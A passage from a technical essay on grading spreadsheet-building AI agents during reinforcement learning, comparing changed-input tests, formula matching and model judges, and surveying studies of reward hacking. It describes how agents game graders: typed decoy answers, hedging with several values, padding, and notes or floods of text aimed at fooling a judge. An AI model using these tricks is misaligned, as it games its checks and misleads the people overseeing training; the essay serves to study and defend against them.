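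The students could even press a button to see the correct numbers, but a student who typed them in would fail when the program changed the data. Changing the data would also help with agents. An agent that found 412.6 in the task folder or in a published solution would still have to build a formula that gave 492.6 when the multiple was 9.

Someone who copied a working formula would still pass this check. In one 1995 course, students averaged 9.5 out of 10 on their computer assignments but 52% on a one-hour computer test, which Blayney took as a sign of too much "cooperation". If an agent copied an old version of the model from the task folder, its formulas would also respond correctly.

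The marking program had one large advantage over a grader of agents' workbooks. The teacher had designed the layout, so the program always had the addresses of the cells to change and the cells to read. In Blayney and Freeman's example, the data is in cells O16 to O22 and the answers go in O26 to O29.

### Comparing formulas with a reference

When the layout is fixed, a grader can also compare the agent's formula with the one in a correct workbook. Tracelight's benchmark works this way, and a correct number earns zero if it was typed in instead of calculated with a formula. The benchmark has 240 prompts based on 80 real Excel models. Agents receive a partly built model and fill in an average of about 980 cells in the simplest tasks and 4,200 in the hardest.

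Tracelight's agent scored 75%, compared with 68% for GPT-5.5 and 66% for Claude Opus 4.8. Because this is a vendor's own test, the results are weak evidence about which agent is best. In a separate count, Tracelight found that GPT-5.5 changed about 65% more cells outside the task than Tracelight's agent did.

The main danger of comparing formulas is that it can reject valid alternatives. All of these calculate the exit equity value correctly:

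- `=D11*D12-D13`
- `=D12*D11-D13`
- `=SUM(D11*D12,-D13)`
- `=D15-D13`, where D15 contains `=D11*D12`

Blayney rejected formula comparison because even basic questions have many equally correct solutions. Tracelight says "the formula logic must be right" but doesn't say whether a correct formula written differently from the reference earns credit.

A grader can reduce the problem by converting formulas to a standard form before comparing them. Chi and colleagues mention this option, although their detailed account of the reward describes comparing values. A standard form might treat `D11*D12` and `D12*D11` as the same, but a calculation spread over several rows would still be hard to match. If the agent designed the whole workbook, its formulas would refer to different cells from those in the reference, so comparing their text would be of little use.

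Uniyal and colleagues instead calculate and compare the formulas' results, so equivalent formulas earn full credit. But a single set of inputs can't distinguish a correct formula from one that happens to give the right number. The changed-input test adds a second set. It accepts all four formulas above and rejects a typed number, and it does not depend on how the agent arranged the calculation.

### Finding the inputs

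To change the exit multiple in an unfamiliar workbook, the grader would first have to search for the label "Exit multiple", and that search can go wrong in the same ways as the search for the answer. Workbook C has three such labels. If the grader changed the upside case's multiple by mistake, the base case would stay at 412.6, and the workbook would fail even if it calculated its answer correctly from the base case's multiple. The same would happen if the grader overwrote a summary-sheet copy of the multiple that the model didn't use.

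With reference tracing, the grader can follow references back from the answer cell and consider only the cells that affect the answer. In workbook C, this leads from the base case's 412.6 to the base case's multiple and leaves out the other two.

It is more reliable to supply the inputs on a fixed sheet. The task might provide an "Inputs" sheet with the exit multiple in B2 and require the agent's model to link to that cell. The agent could still design everything else. The prompt has to state the requirement clearly, because an analyst might otherwise reasonably copy the 8.0 to a separate assumptions sheet and build a sound model from there, and changing B2 would then have no effect.

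Alternatively, the agent could identify the inputs by giving each one an agreed Excel name, such as `Exit_Multiple`. Naming an unconnected cell wouldn't help the agent, because the answer wouldn't change when that cell's value did.

Even when the grader finds the right inputs, the test checks only the part of the calculation that runs from them to the answer. Suppose the task also asks for a ten-year forecast that leads to the exit EBITDA of 80. An agent could type 80, 8.0 and 227.4 on a small side sheet, calculate the equity value from them, and leave out the forecast. Its answer would still change correctly when the grader changed any of the three inputs. To catch this, the grader would have to change something earlier in the model, such as first-year sales.

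The new expected value is then harder to work out. A person can calculate 80 × 9 − 227.4 by hand, but the effect of lower sales may pass through taxes, loan payments and interest over ten years. The grader can make the same change in a correct reference workbook and recalculate both workbooks. But an agent that made different, reasonable assumptions about costs would get a different answer, so this works best when the task specifies those assumptions.

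### Recalculating the workbook

The changed-input test also needs software that calculates formulas as Excel does. Chi and colleagues use Excel itself, running on a separate Windows server. The process works in several steps:

1. The training program uploads the agent's workbook and immediately receives a job number.
2. The server puts the job in a queue.
3. When a copy of Excel is free, it opens the workbook, recalculates it and saves the results.
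4. The grader checks the specified cells and records the reward.
5. The training program, which has been checking the job number from time to time, collects the reward.

The queue is necessary because recalculation time is unpredictable. If the training program kept a connection open while it waited, expensive processors might sit idle, and a slow job could lose its connection. The server keeps several copies of Excel running to avoid the delay of starting it for each workbook. It restarts any copy that uses too much memory, for example more than 4 GB, and sets a time limit for every job.

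Chi and colleagues considered simpler alternatives but rejected LibreOffice, a free office suite, because it lacked some of Excel's functions and handled others slightly differently. They also rejected two Python libraries that calculate formulas without Excel. One, called formulas, supported 483 of 536 functions (90.1%). The other, xlcalculator, didn't support array formulas, which can work on a whole range of cells at once. Its documentation also listed differences from Excel in several functions, including VLOOKUP, which finds a value in a table, and YEARFRAC, which gives the time between two dates in years.

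Differences like these can matter in a financial model, where YEARFRAC may determine how much interest a company owes. Chi and colleagues were concerned that the differences would make rewards inconsistent. The Python libraries were also much slower than Excel on workbooks with many formulas.

Uniyal and colleagues nevertheless use the formulas library in their grader. Any of these programs could handle workbook A, which needs only multiplication and subtraction. A grader could use a Python library for simple files and send a workbook to Excel if it contains a function the library doesn't support. If the grader counted the unsupported function as the agent's error, it would fail honest work.

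The changed-input test requires extra recalculations. Chi and colleagues recalculate each finished workbook once to compute its reward, so a group of eight attempts takes eight recalculations. Changing all the inputs together would raise this to 16, and changing three inputs separately would raise it to 32. Their grader doesn't change any inputs, but their server already recalculates workbooks on request while an agent is working, so it could recalculate altered copies too.

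### Loops, macros and legitimate typed values

Some legitimate models contain a circular reference, a loop in which a formula depends on its own result. Interest calculations are a common cause. Suppose a company starts the year with debt of 250, has 46.47 available before interest to repay it, and pays 10% interest on the average of its opening and closing debt. The interest depends on the closing debt, which depends on how much cash is left after interest.

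Excel can solve this by repeated calculation. If it starts with a closing debt of 250, the interest is 25.0 and the closing debt comes to 228.5. Using that figure gives 227.5, and the next round gives 227.4, after which the answer barely changes. But Excel does this only if the user has turned on iterative calculation, and it applies one setting to all open workbooks. A server that keeps Excel running therefore has to apply the right setting for each file, or a sound model could fail because of the workbook opened before it. A loop that never settles is a fault in the model, and Lu and colleagues cap the score of any workbook with an unresolved one.

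Other analysts handle the loop with a macro, which is a small program stored in the workbook. The macro pastes the latest interest figure into the model as a typed number, so after an input changes, the answer won't be fully correct until the macro runs again. If the grader doesn't run the macro, it may reject a legitimate model. Running it means executing code the agent wrote, which the grader must isolate from the rest of the system. A task that doesn't need macros can avoid the problem by forbidding them.

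Sometimes the right answer is a plain number rather than a formula. Excel's Goal Seek tool finds the input that produces a chosen result, such as the purchase price that gives investors a 20% annual return, and writes it into a cell as a plain number. That number won't update when another assumption changes, so a changed-input test would fail an agent for using a standard Excel feature.

A task may also ask for fixed values. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, show a SpreadsheetBench task that requires hardcoded sums. They revised Anthropic's spreadsheet instructions for agents, which said to use formulas for every calculation. Their version for GPT-5.4 mini calls for formulas when the workbook should update and allows typed results when the prompt asks for them. With all the revisions, the model's pass rate on 200 tasks rose from 39.5% to 51.5%, but they don't isolate the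 effect of this rule. A grader needs the same exception, or it will mark an agent down for following the prompt.

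## The case for having a model read the workbook

A program that checks calculations needs a rule for every legitimate exception, such as a Goal Seek result or a prompt that asks for typed numbers. A language model can instead read the prompt and the workbook and decide whether the agent did the task. Researchers call such a model a judge. It usually works from a rubric, a list of criteria it marks as met or unmet.

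A judge could tell workbooks C and E apart as a person would, by seeing what changes from one formula to the next. In D, a label search misses the conflicting 455.0 because the model's label has been renamed "Shareholder proceeds", but a reader who knows that this is another name for the exit equity value could still find it. That reader would also accept "Equity value at exit", or 412,600 on a sheet headed "USD thousands", without a list of permitted variations.

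### Agreement with finance experts

MBABench provides the most direct evidence that a model can grade workbooks by reading them. Yen and colleagues took its tasks from two financial modelling competitions and a training company. In one task, the agent receives a PDF about the purchase of a fictional company and must build a linked income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement, then calculate the investor's return over ten years. The median reference solution has about 2,600 cells on four sheets, so nobody could list every acceptable layout.

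The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rubric and structured versions of the reference solution and the agent's workbook. It passes or fails the workbook on each criterion and explains where and why any failure occurred. Its accuracy against 408 expert annotations was 92%, and its balanced accuracy, which gives passes and failures equal weight, was 88%.

Across twelve agent-built workbooks, the judge was right about hardcoded values every time but wrong about the final calculations in three. The sample is small, but it suggests that a judge can be good at noticing typed numbers and worse at deciding whether an answer is correct, which a program with a reference value can do easily.

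Yen and colleagues also planted errors in correct workbooks. The judge caught all five cases of hardcoding but missed both errors in absolute references, which keep pointing to the same cell when a user copies the formula. They use this kind of error to illustrate why grading needs a model, since only the context shows whether a reference should be absolute.

The agents often hardcoded values. The Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT, along with ChatGPT Pro, tended to type in values, usually correct ones, instead of writing formulas. The judge detected two faults that comparing values would miss. It failed the trading simulation with pasted results because its "core logic is not implemented with formulas", and it flagged the formula that added up the wrong four quarters.

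To establish this reliability, two MBAs and three finance professionals spent more than 700 hours refining the rubric, planting errors and annotating workbooks.

### Making the judge inspect the file

A judge that only skims a workbook can make the same mistake as a label lookup. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator whose initial checks of a budget workbook looked at labels and headers, which could be present even if the totals were wrong. An improved evaluator read the expense and revenue cells, so it could recompute the totals.

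Lin and colleagues used such an evaluator to choose among an agent's attempts and improve its instructions. Without active inspection, the agent's pass rate fell from 37.0% to 34.3% on business workflows and from 49.5% to 46.0% on banking tasks. These figures measure the agent's results, so they are only indirect evidence of the evaluator's accuracy.

Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, let a grader develop its own working method. One agent edits workbooks and another grades them, while a third rewrites their instructions in alternating rounds. The grader's instructions for SpreadsheetBench started out empty and eventually included these steps:

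1. Before looking at the agent's output, work out what a correct result must contain, and calculate the expected answer if possible.
2. Compare the output with the original workbook cell by cell, looking for both the requested changes and accidental damage.
3. Read the formulas as well as their calculated values.
4. Check the agent's claims against the file.

Deriving the criteria first should help with workbook E, because a judge that has already written down "exit EBITDA times exit multiple, minus net debt at exit" is less likely to accept either of the other formulas. The cell-by-cell comparison is less useful when the agent starts from a blank file, because every cell is new.

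Gao and colleagues tested the grader on pairs of outputs, checking whether it scored the better one higher and giving half credit for a tie. Guessing would score 50%. On SpreadsheetBench, where one output in each pair passed and the other failed, the new instructions raised agreement from 71.9% to 72.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. On workbook tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, agreement rose from 68.4% to 78.5%. The GDPval pairs were harder because the researchers selected cases in which superficial features favoured the worse output.

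The benchmarks' own evaluators decided which output was better, without human judgments, so some disagreements may not be grader errors. Even so, the SpreadsheetBench result shows that a sensible checklist doesn't guarantee accurate grading.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system, SAURON, which separates searching for evidence from checking it. An investigator searches the final files and the record of the agent's actions, and must give the location of the evidence for each claim it makes. A verifier then retrieves the content at that location. Ordinary code checks exact values, while a separate model call, which is given only the claim and the cited passage, checks interpretations. The system accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it.

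Suppose the agent behind workbook D reports that it has "completed the model, with an exit equity value of 412.6". SAURON's investigator could not rely on that statement and would have to cite the typed number on the first sheet and the formula in the model. Code could confirm that the formula gives 455.0.

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 personal-assistant tasks, such as reviewing a user's subscriptions, with 2,586 criteria that people had labelled. They compared judges by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed failures and false alarms. SAURON scored 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the next-best judge and 0.65 for one that read only the agent's final response. In another test, it caught 97% of planted faults, which included fabricated claims and simulated reward hacking, and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean copies.

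SAURON disagreed with the human labels on 65 criteria, and in 48 of these cases it read the criterion more strictly than the people did. A rubric for duplicate values therefore needs careful wording, because a literal judge could reject workbooks B and C under the criterion "the workbook states one exit equity value". A better criterion would be "every figure labelled exit equity value is correct for the scenario it describes", which accepts B and C but rejects D and E. Workbook F would still meet it, so the rubric also needs a criterion about the calculation. The judge could check the calculation by tracing references or changing inputs.

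### What happens when an agent trains against a judge

A judge that agrees with experts on finished work may still fail in training, where an agent has many chances to find the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using written answers to medical and science questions, so their results apply to spreadsheets only by analogy. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with rewards based on the rubric criteria that a judge marked as met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

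A panel of three stronger models graded the answers, but its grades did not affect training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
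|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria before training. During training, the reward it gave kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off, so by the end most of its new credit was undeserved. The stronger judge did not get worse in this way, but the panel still rejected roughly a fifth of the new credit it gave.

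Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. In 36% of these mistakes, they accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, they gave credit for something the answer had not stated. In the remaining 29%, they accepted a loose match. A spreadsheet judge could make the first kind of mistake with workbook D, whose formula uses the right EBITDA and multiple but the wrong debt.

Even a judge that applies a rubric accurately can reward poor work if the rubric leaves something out. After a model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer and less accurate.

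Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because criteria that reward including something carried about 90% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed. A spreadsheet rubric could have the same bias if it gave marks for an equity value, a scenario table and a summary but deducted nothing for contradictory answers. An agent would then have a reason to hedge by giving several answers, even if the judge applied the rubric accurately.

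Agents can also exploit the judge's difficulty with strange input. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps, and its verifier includes a model judge. During training, an agent produced unusual text that overwhelmed the judge. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) call this "judge-hacking" in *Gaia2*. They added checks to the verifier to prevent it.

An agent has many ways to try something similar in a workbook. It could fill a sheet with irrelevant text, or add a note claiming that a senior analyst had approved the typed 412.6. A judge would read the note, which a label lookup would ignore. SAURON's separate checks should help, because the model call that assesses a claim is given only the cited passage.

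### Cost and repeatability

Judging also costs much more than a lookup. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON cost about $298 for the 100 personal-assistant tasks, or about $3 per task, with an average of 26 criteria per task. In the planted-fault test, each check cost $0.21 and took 30 seconds. At those rates, grading 10,000 workbooks would cost between $2,100 and $30,000, although long workbooks could cost more. In a smaller test, turning off claim verification reduced the cost by 40% but lowered F1 by 0.03. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that weak judges remain common in training partly because strong ones cost more.

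A model may also give different verdicts on the same file, which adds noise to training just as random choice does. If a model passes a borderline workbook 80% of the time, eight identical copies in a GRPO group have only a 17% chance of all receiving the same verdict. Taking the majority of three verdicts for each copy would raise that chance to 42%, but it would require three times as many model calls.

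Reusing the first verdict for identical files takes less compute, but that verdict can be wrong. If the judge has to cite cells, a researcher can at least see why a workbook failed.

### Letting a program handle the clear cases

A grader can avoid much of the cost and noise by using a judge only when a program can't decide. Froger and colleagues' verifier divides the work similarly, comparing fixed items such as identifiers exactly and using a model only for flexible text such as messages. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the verifier agreed with people 98% of the time, while a model judge working alone agreed 72% of the time. The judge's precision was 0.53, so nearly half of the attempts it passed should have failed. The verifier used Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the advantage might be smaller with a current judge.

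For spreadsheets, a judge could serve as the slower check for workbooks that pass any-match but fail all-match. The full process could look like this:

1. A program recalculates the workbook and lists every candidate cell with its value, formula, sheet and nearby headings.
2. If it finds candidates but none holds the expected value, the workbook fails.
3. If every candidate holds the expected value, the program checks the calculation and passes or fails the workbook.
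4. If the candidates disagree, or the program finds no matching label, the judge examines the workbook.

| Workbook | What the program lists | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 412.6 in the model and in a linked summary | Program: the values agree and both respond to changed inputs | Pass |
| C | 412.6, 332.6 and 492.6, from one formula at three multiples | Judge: the headings identify the base case | Pass |
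| D | A typed 412.6 and a calculated 455.0 | Judge: the typed answer contradicts the model | Fail |
| E | Three formulas that treat the debt differently | Judge: nothing identifies one of them as the answer | Fail |

If the program runs the changed-input test before calling the judge, D fails at that point and only C and E need a judge.

The grader should ask the judge, "Does the workbook identify one value as the answer to the task?" If it instead asks, "Which cell contains the correct exit equity value?", a competent judge will choose the second formula in E. The workbook will then pass because the judge accounted for the debt correctly, even though the agent never chose an answer. In C, the "Base" heading identifies the answer. The judge should have to cite that heading so that the program can confirm it exists. The judge doesn't need the expected value, and withholding it prevents a matching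 number from influencing the verdict.

The judge should not be able to overturn a failure the program has already established. Otherwise, an agent whose typed answer failed the changed-input test could add a conflicting number to get a second chance with a grader that might be easier to fool. An honest agent's workbook with an unusual layout would still reach the judge through step 4. If one workbook in ten went to the judge at $0.21 each, judging would cost $210 per 10,000 workbooks instead of $2,100.

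## Do agents learn these exploits in training?

Recalculating workbooks and using judges cost money, and strict label rules reject some honest work. Whether these defences are worth it depends partly on how often agents would exploit a more lenient lookup. Any-match is a cheap way to accept unfamiliar layouts if agents rarely exploit it, but it could ruin a training run if training turns an occasional decoy or hedge into a habit.

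One argument for concern is that training strengthens whatever is rewarded, so a trick that appears in a few attempts should spread until it accounts for most of the passes. Others might expect false passes to stay about as common as they were at the start, because an agent has to find a trick by chance before training can reward it, and a false pass gets no more reward than a genuine one.

### How a score can rise while correctness falls

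Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a simple way to keep track of this. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training in which a program checks the answers.) For a grader that accepts every correct answer:

- accepted answers = correct answers + accepted errors
- hacked share = accepted errors / accepted answers

Training raises the number of accepted answers, whether they are correct or hacked. The number of correct answers is the accepted total times (1 − hacked share), so it falls if the hacked share rises fast enough.

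The agent in the any-match section assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to its three treatments of the debt. Under any-match, it passes 50% of the time if it commits to the most likely treatment and 80% of the time if it writes down the two most likely. In a simple model of training, 5% of its attempts hedge in this way at first, and after each round, each approach becomes more or less common in proportion to how often it passed. This model is much simpler than GRPO, but it also favors approaches that pass more often. The ratio of hedging to committing grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 per round.

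| Rounds of training | Attempts that hedge | Correct | Accepted errors | Pass rate | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 47.5% | 4.0% | 51.5% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 25.6% | 37.2% | 20.5% | 57.7% | 35.6% |
| 8 | 69.3% | 15.3% | 55.5% | 70.8% | 78.3% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 3.2% | 74.9% | 78.1% | 96.0% |

The pass rate rises steadily while correct work almost disappears. Under first-match grading, with the most likely answer listed first, both approaches would pass half the time, so hedging would stay at 5%. The example also assumes the agent never gets better at the task. If it learned to tell the treatments apart, hedging would lose its advantage.

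Moya and colleagues identify two effects on the hacked share. First, accepted errors contribute more to each training update as they become more common. Second, learning to give correct answers rather than rejected ones can spill over and make accepted errors even more likely, though the spillover can also work in the other direction and protect correct answers. In a spreadsheet, learning to write the exact label would probably help both honest workbooks and decoys.

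The researchers tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with two others, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The grader checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a twelve-digit hint. Its first ten digits were not all correct, but its last two were, so copying the hint earned full reward.

Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The hacked share rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. The pattern was the same in all five repetitions.

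This is good evidence that training can quickly amplify an already common exploit, but it doesn't show that a model would discover one. The researchers had already trained the model on examples that copied the hint, and 39% of its responses were accepted errors before GRPO began. In simpler simulations, the result depended heavily on the initial hacked share. Correctness fell throughout when that share was 50%, rose and then fell at 30%, and was still improving at 10% when the simulation ended.

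Moya and colleagues also prove that the grader's verdicts alone can't reveal which accepted answers are wrong, because the training record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Finding these errors requires checking a sample by other means. When they checked about a quarter of the accepted answers, roughly 72 per run, and used the results to correct the training, correctness reached 95.2%.

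### How rare an exploit can be

A decoy or hedge might be much rarer at the start of training than the copied hint was. Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for training models, ran experiments with planted exploits of known rarity (*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, 2026). It asked Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded those that contained a particular word that was not in the prompt.

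| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Training steps until half did |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of stories when the run ended at step 100 and was still spreading. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, but the data only go down to a frequency of about one story in 640, or about one every five steps at 128 stories per step. An exploit that a model would produce once in a million attempts would probably never appear in a run of this length, so training couldn't reward it.

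A second set of experiments rewarded the word "silver" alongside a writing task with several explicit requirements. The word spread fastest, in 38 steps, when the model had to meet every requirement to earn any credit for the task, which it almost never did. It spread slowest, in 77 steps, when the model could earn partial credit and gradually improve. Very easy tasks fell in between. Prime Intellect attributes this to the model having only the hidden reward to learn from when it can't improve at the task itself. A difficult spreadsheet task with a single pass-or-fail check is close to the all-or-nothing condition, where the word spread fastest.

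Instructions against the exploit did not help. With an instruction in the prompt not to write about metals, the use of "silver" began rising sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. A three-billion-parameter version of the model learned the exploit more slowly but showed the same reversal. These are small models, so a larger agent might follow such an instruction better.

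The experiments are also cheap enough for a grader's author to repeat. Prime Intellect says they cost $0.64 and take 30 minutes. The results may not apply directly to decoys, mainly because the planted word always earned extra reward, whereas a decoy earns reward only if the typed number is right.

### Listing answers instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied an exploit that nobody had planted. They gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for the rule that separated them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The grader checked only whether the answer sorted those trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing each train's direction, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound".

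To catch this, the researchers checked the same answer against a copy of the task with every train and car renamed. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list fails because its names no longer exist. The changed-input test separates a formula from a typed number in much the same way.

They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for about 500 steps, changing only the grader. With the ordinary grader, the reward and the score on renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept rising while the score on renamed tasks levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming grader, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

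This is the best evidence that a weak grader can cause a model to learn an exploit, because the two runs differed only in the grader. But it is one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle. Anyone who had stopped at step 200 would have found nothing wrong.

Helff and colleagues found the same shortcut in some released models. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano used it 184 times, GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort 59 times, and GPT-5 once. Models without this kind of training never used it, but neither did two Olmo 3 models that had it, so the training doesn't always produce the shortcut. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, used it on 13 of 1,000 puzzles.

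*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports similar results from a broader comparison of four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In each pair, the later model exploited flaws in the tasks 32% to 170% more often. On average, the rate rose by 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others.

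In one of the coding tasks, the agent had to answer questions stored in separate files, but one file was empty. The prompt said that the grader would check only that every answer was present and correctly formatted, so the agent could pass by inventing an answer for the empty file. This is similar to typing a plausible number beside the required label. But some of the increase in cheating reflects ability rather than inclination, because the earlier models sometimes didn't get far enough in the task to cheat.

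### Rewards that ignore extra answers

The closest published parallel to hedging is in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action. The model had to cite which of ten features had decided the outcome. The researchers could compute the true reasons exactly, so they could score every explanation for missing and irrelevant features.

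Some runs used a weaker reward, which checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 steps, the model scored 0.940 on this reward, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the true score reached an average of 0.871. The model trained on the weaker reward had learned to pad its answers. In one case, it cited eight features when three had decided the outcome.

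A different reward that credited finding true reasons and also ignored extras had the same effect. Any-match has the same weakness. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend penalizing irrelevant items, and all-match does so severely.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, the model trained with the weaker reward ended with a lower true score than the comparison model in all ten runs. The gap exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. But it was smaller than in the original experiment, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with about 0.218.

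### Training runs in which exploits did not spread

The main counterexample is *Investigating reward hacking* by EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. Some exploits were trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code, while others were hard to find. Every problem contained enough clues to work out the exploit.

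The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions, with many forms of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one typical run, the gap between the flawed grader's reward and a secure grader's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this gap overstated the amount of exploitation, because many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed grader missed.

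The choice of model may explain part of this, because models that are similarly able to find exploits can differ widely in how often they use them unprompted. EleutherAI later trained several models directly on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

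Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested ordinary grading mistakes instead of planted exploits, and fixed the analysis plan before collecting the data. In the main experiment, Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks. Some runs were graded with the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the others with about 105 stricter tests per task.

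The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but this had little effect on what the models learned. On new tasks, the two groups' pass rates differed by only 0.20 points, with an estimated upper limit of 0.75. False passes made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to count as growth.

Two other small models gave similar results. Their false passes didn't increase even when Zhang doubled the training to 800 steps, although the test on one of them could have missed a moderate rise. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, so Zhang concludes that the weak tests were rewarding existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

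About half of the apparent false passes were real errors. Most of the others came from faults in the stricter tests.

### Why the results differ

The studies used different models, tasks and lengths of training, so no single factor can explain all the results. But two differences fit the pattern well.

| Study | How common was the exploit at the start? | Did one trick work on every task? | Did it spread? |
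|---|---|---|---|
| Moya and colleagues | Very common: 39% of answers | Yes, copying the hint | Yes, within 20 rounds |
| Prime Intellect | From 0.16% to 84% of stories | Yes, adding the word | Yes, more slowly when rare |
| Helff and colleagues | Not reported for the training runs | Yes, listing the trains | Yes, after about 250 steps |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Some padding from the start | Yes, citing more features | Yes |
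| EleutherAI | Apparently rare | No, 26 kinds of exploit | Slowly or not at all |
| Zhang | About 15% of passes | No, different mistakes on different tasks | No |

Training can only strengthen an exploit that has already appeared, which probably explains much of EleutherAI's result. Zhang's models had plenty of false passes from the beginning, but no common habit produced them. The largest group of real errors came from a single task, and all 55 wrong programs in it were different. Rewarding one of them would do little to help the model pass the next task with a wrong program. By contrast, a model that learned to list trains could use that method on every puzzle.

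### What carries over to spreadsheets

Decoys and hedges look more like the exploits that spread. If every task in a training environment uses a label lookup, copying the label beside another number might work on all of them.

Agents already build summary sheets that repeat labels, which is ordinary good practice, and they also type calculated numbers into cells. An agent could therefore produce rewarded duplicates without looking for an exploit. This is an inference from how agents build workbooks, since none of these experiments trained an agent on spreadsheets.

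Typed summaries could spread without any intent to deceive. Suppose an agent calculates the exit equity value in Python and builds the model in Excel. In some attempts it links the summary to the model, and in others it types in the Python result. If the Excel formulas contain a mistake, the linked summary shows the wrong number and fails, while the typed one still shows 412.6 and passes under first-match. Typed summaries would then pass more often than linked ones, and GRPO would make them more common. Training would produce many workbooks like D, in which a typed answer comes before a faulty model.

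This drift would do less damage than the takeover in Moya and colleagues' experiment. The agent would still need to calculate the right answer somewhere, so it might remain good at finance while getting worse at building models that people can use. All-match would remove most of the advantage of typing the summary, and the changed-input test would remove all of it.

Hedging under any-match is the greater concern. It works on any task with a few plausible answers, and the experiment on padded explanations suggests that models learn to add items when extras aren't penalized. Hedging brings no advantage under first-match, so Zhang's flat result is a better guide there.

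How fast any of this would happen is harder to predict. The models in the controlled training experiments had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and most produced short answers in a single step. A spreadsheet agent may take dozens of steps to build a file, which makes it harder to trace a reward to the step that earned it, so a new habit could take longer to form. On the other hand, a more capable agent may discover sooner that repeating labels increases its reward.

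A grader's author can check for this risk before training by having the untrained agent attempt each task several times and grading the workbooks with both the lenient lookup and a stricter check. Zhang did this with coding tasks. False passes later made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the tasks that had looked weak beforehand and 2.1% on the rest. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes another way to test a grader before training, by deliberately attacking it.

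The author can also run the changed-input test during training, for example on 100 passing workbooks every 50 steps. The share that fail is an estimate of the share that passed by exploiting the grader, though it also includes any honest workbooks that the test wrongly rejects. A rise from 5 failures to 20 would be a reason to stop the run, even if the agent's score was still improving.

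## How many honest workbooks does each defence reject?

Any rule that blocks decoys and hedges can also reject honest work. A grader's author can measure both errors before training by grading a set of workbooks that people have already judged:

- false-pass rate = bad workbooks that pass / all bad workbooks
- false-rejection rate = honest workbooks that fail / all honest workbooks

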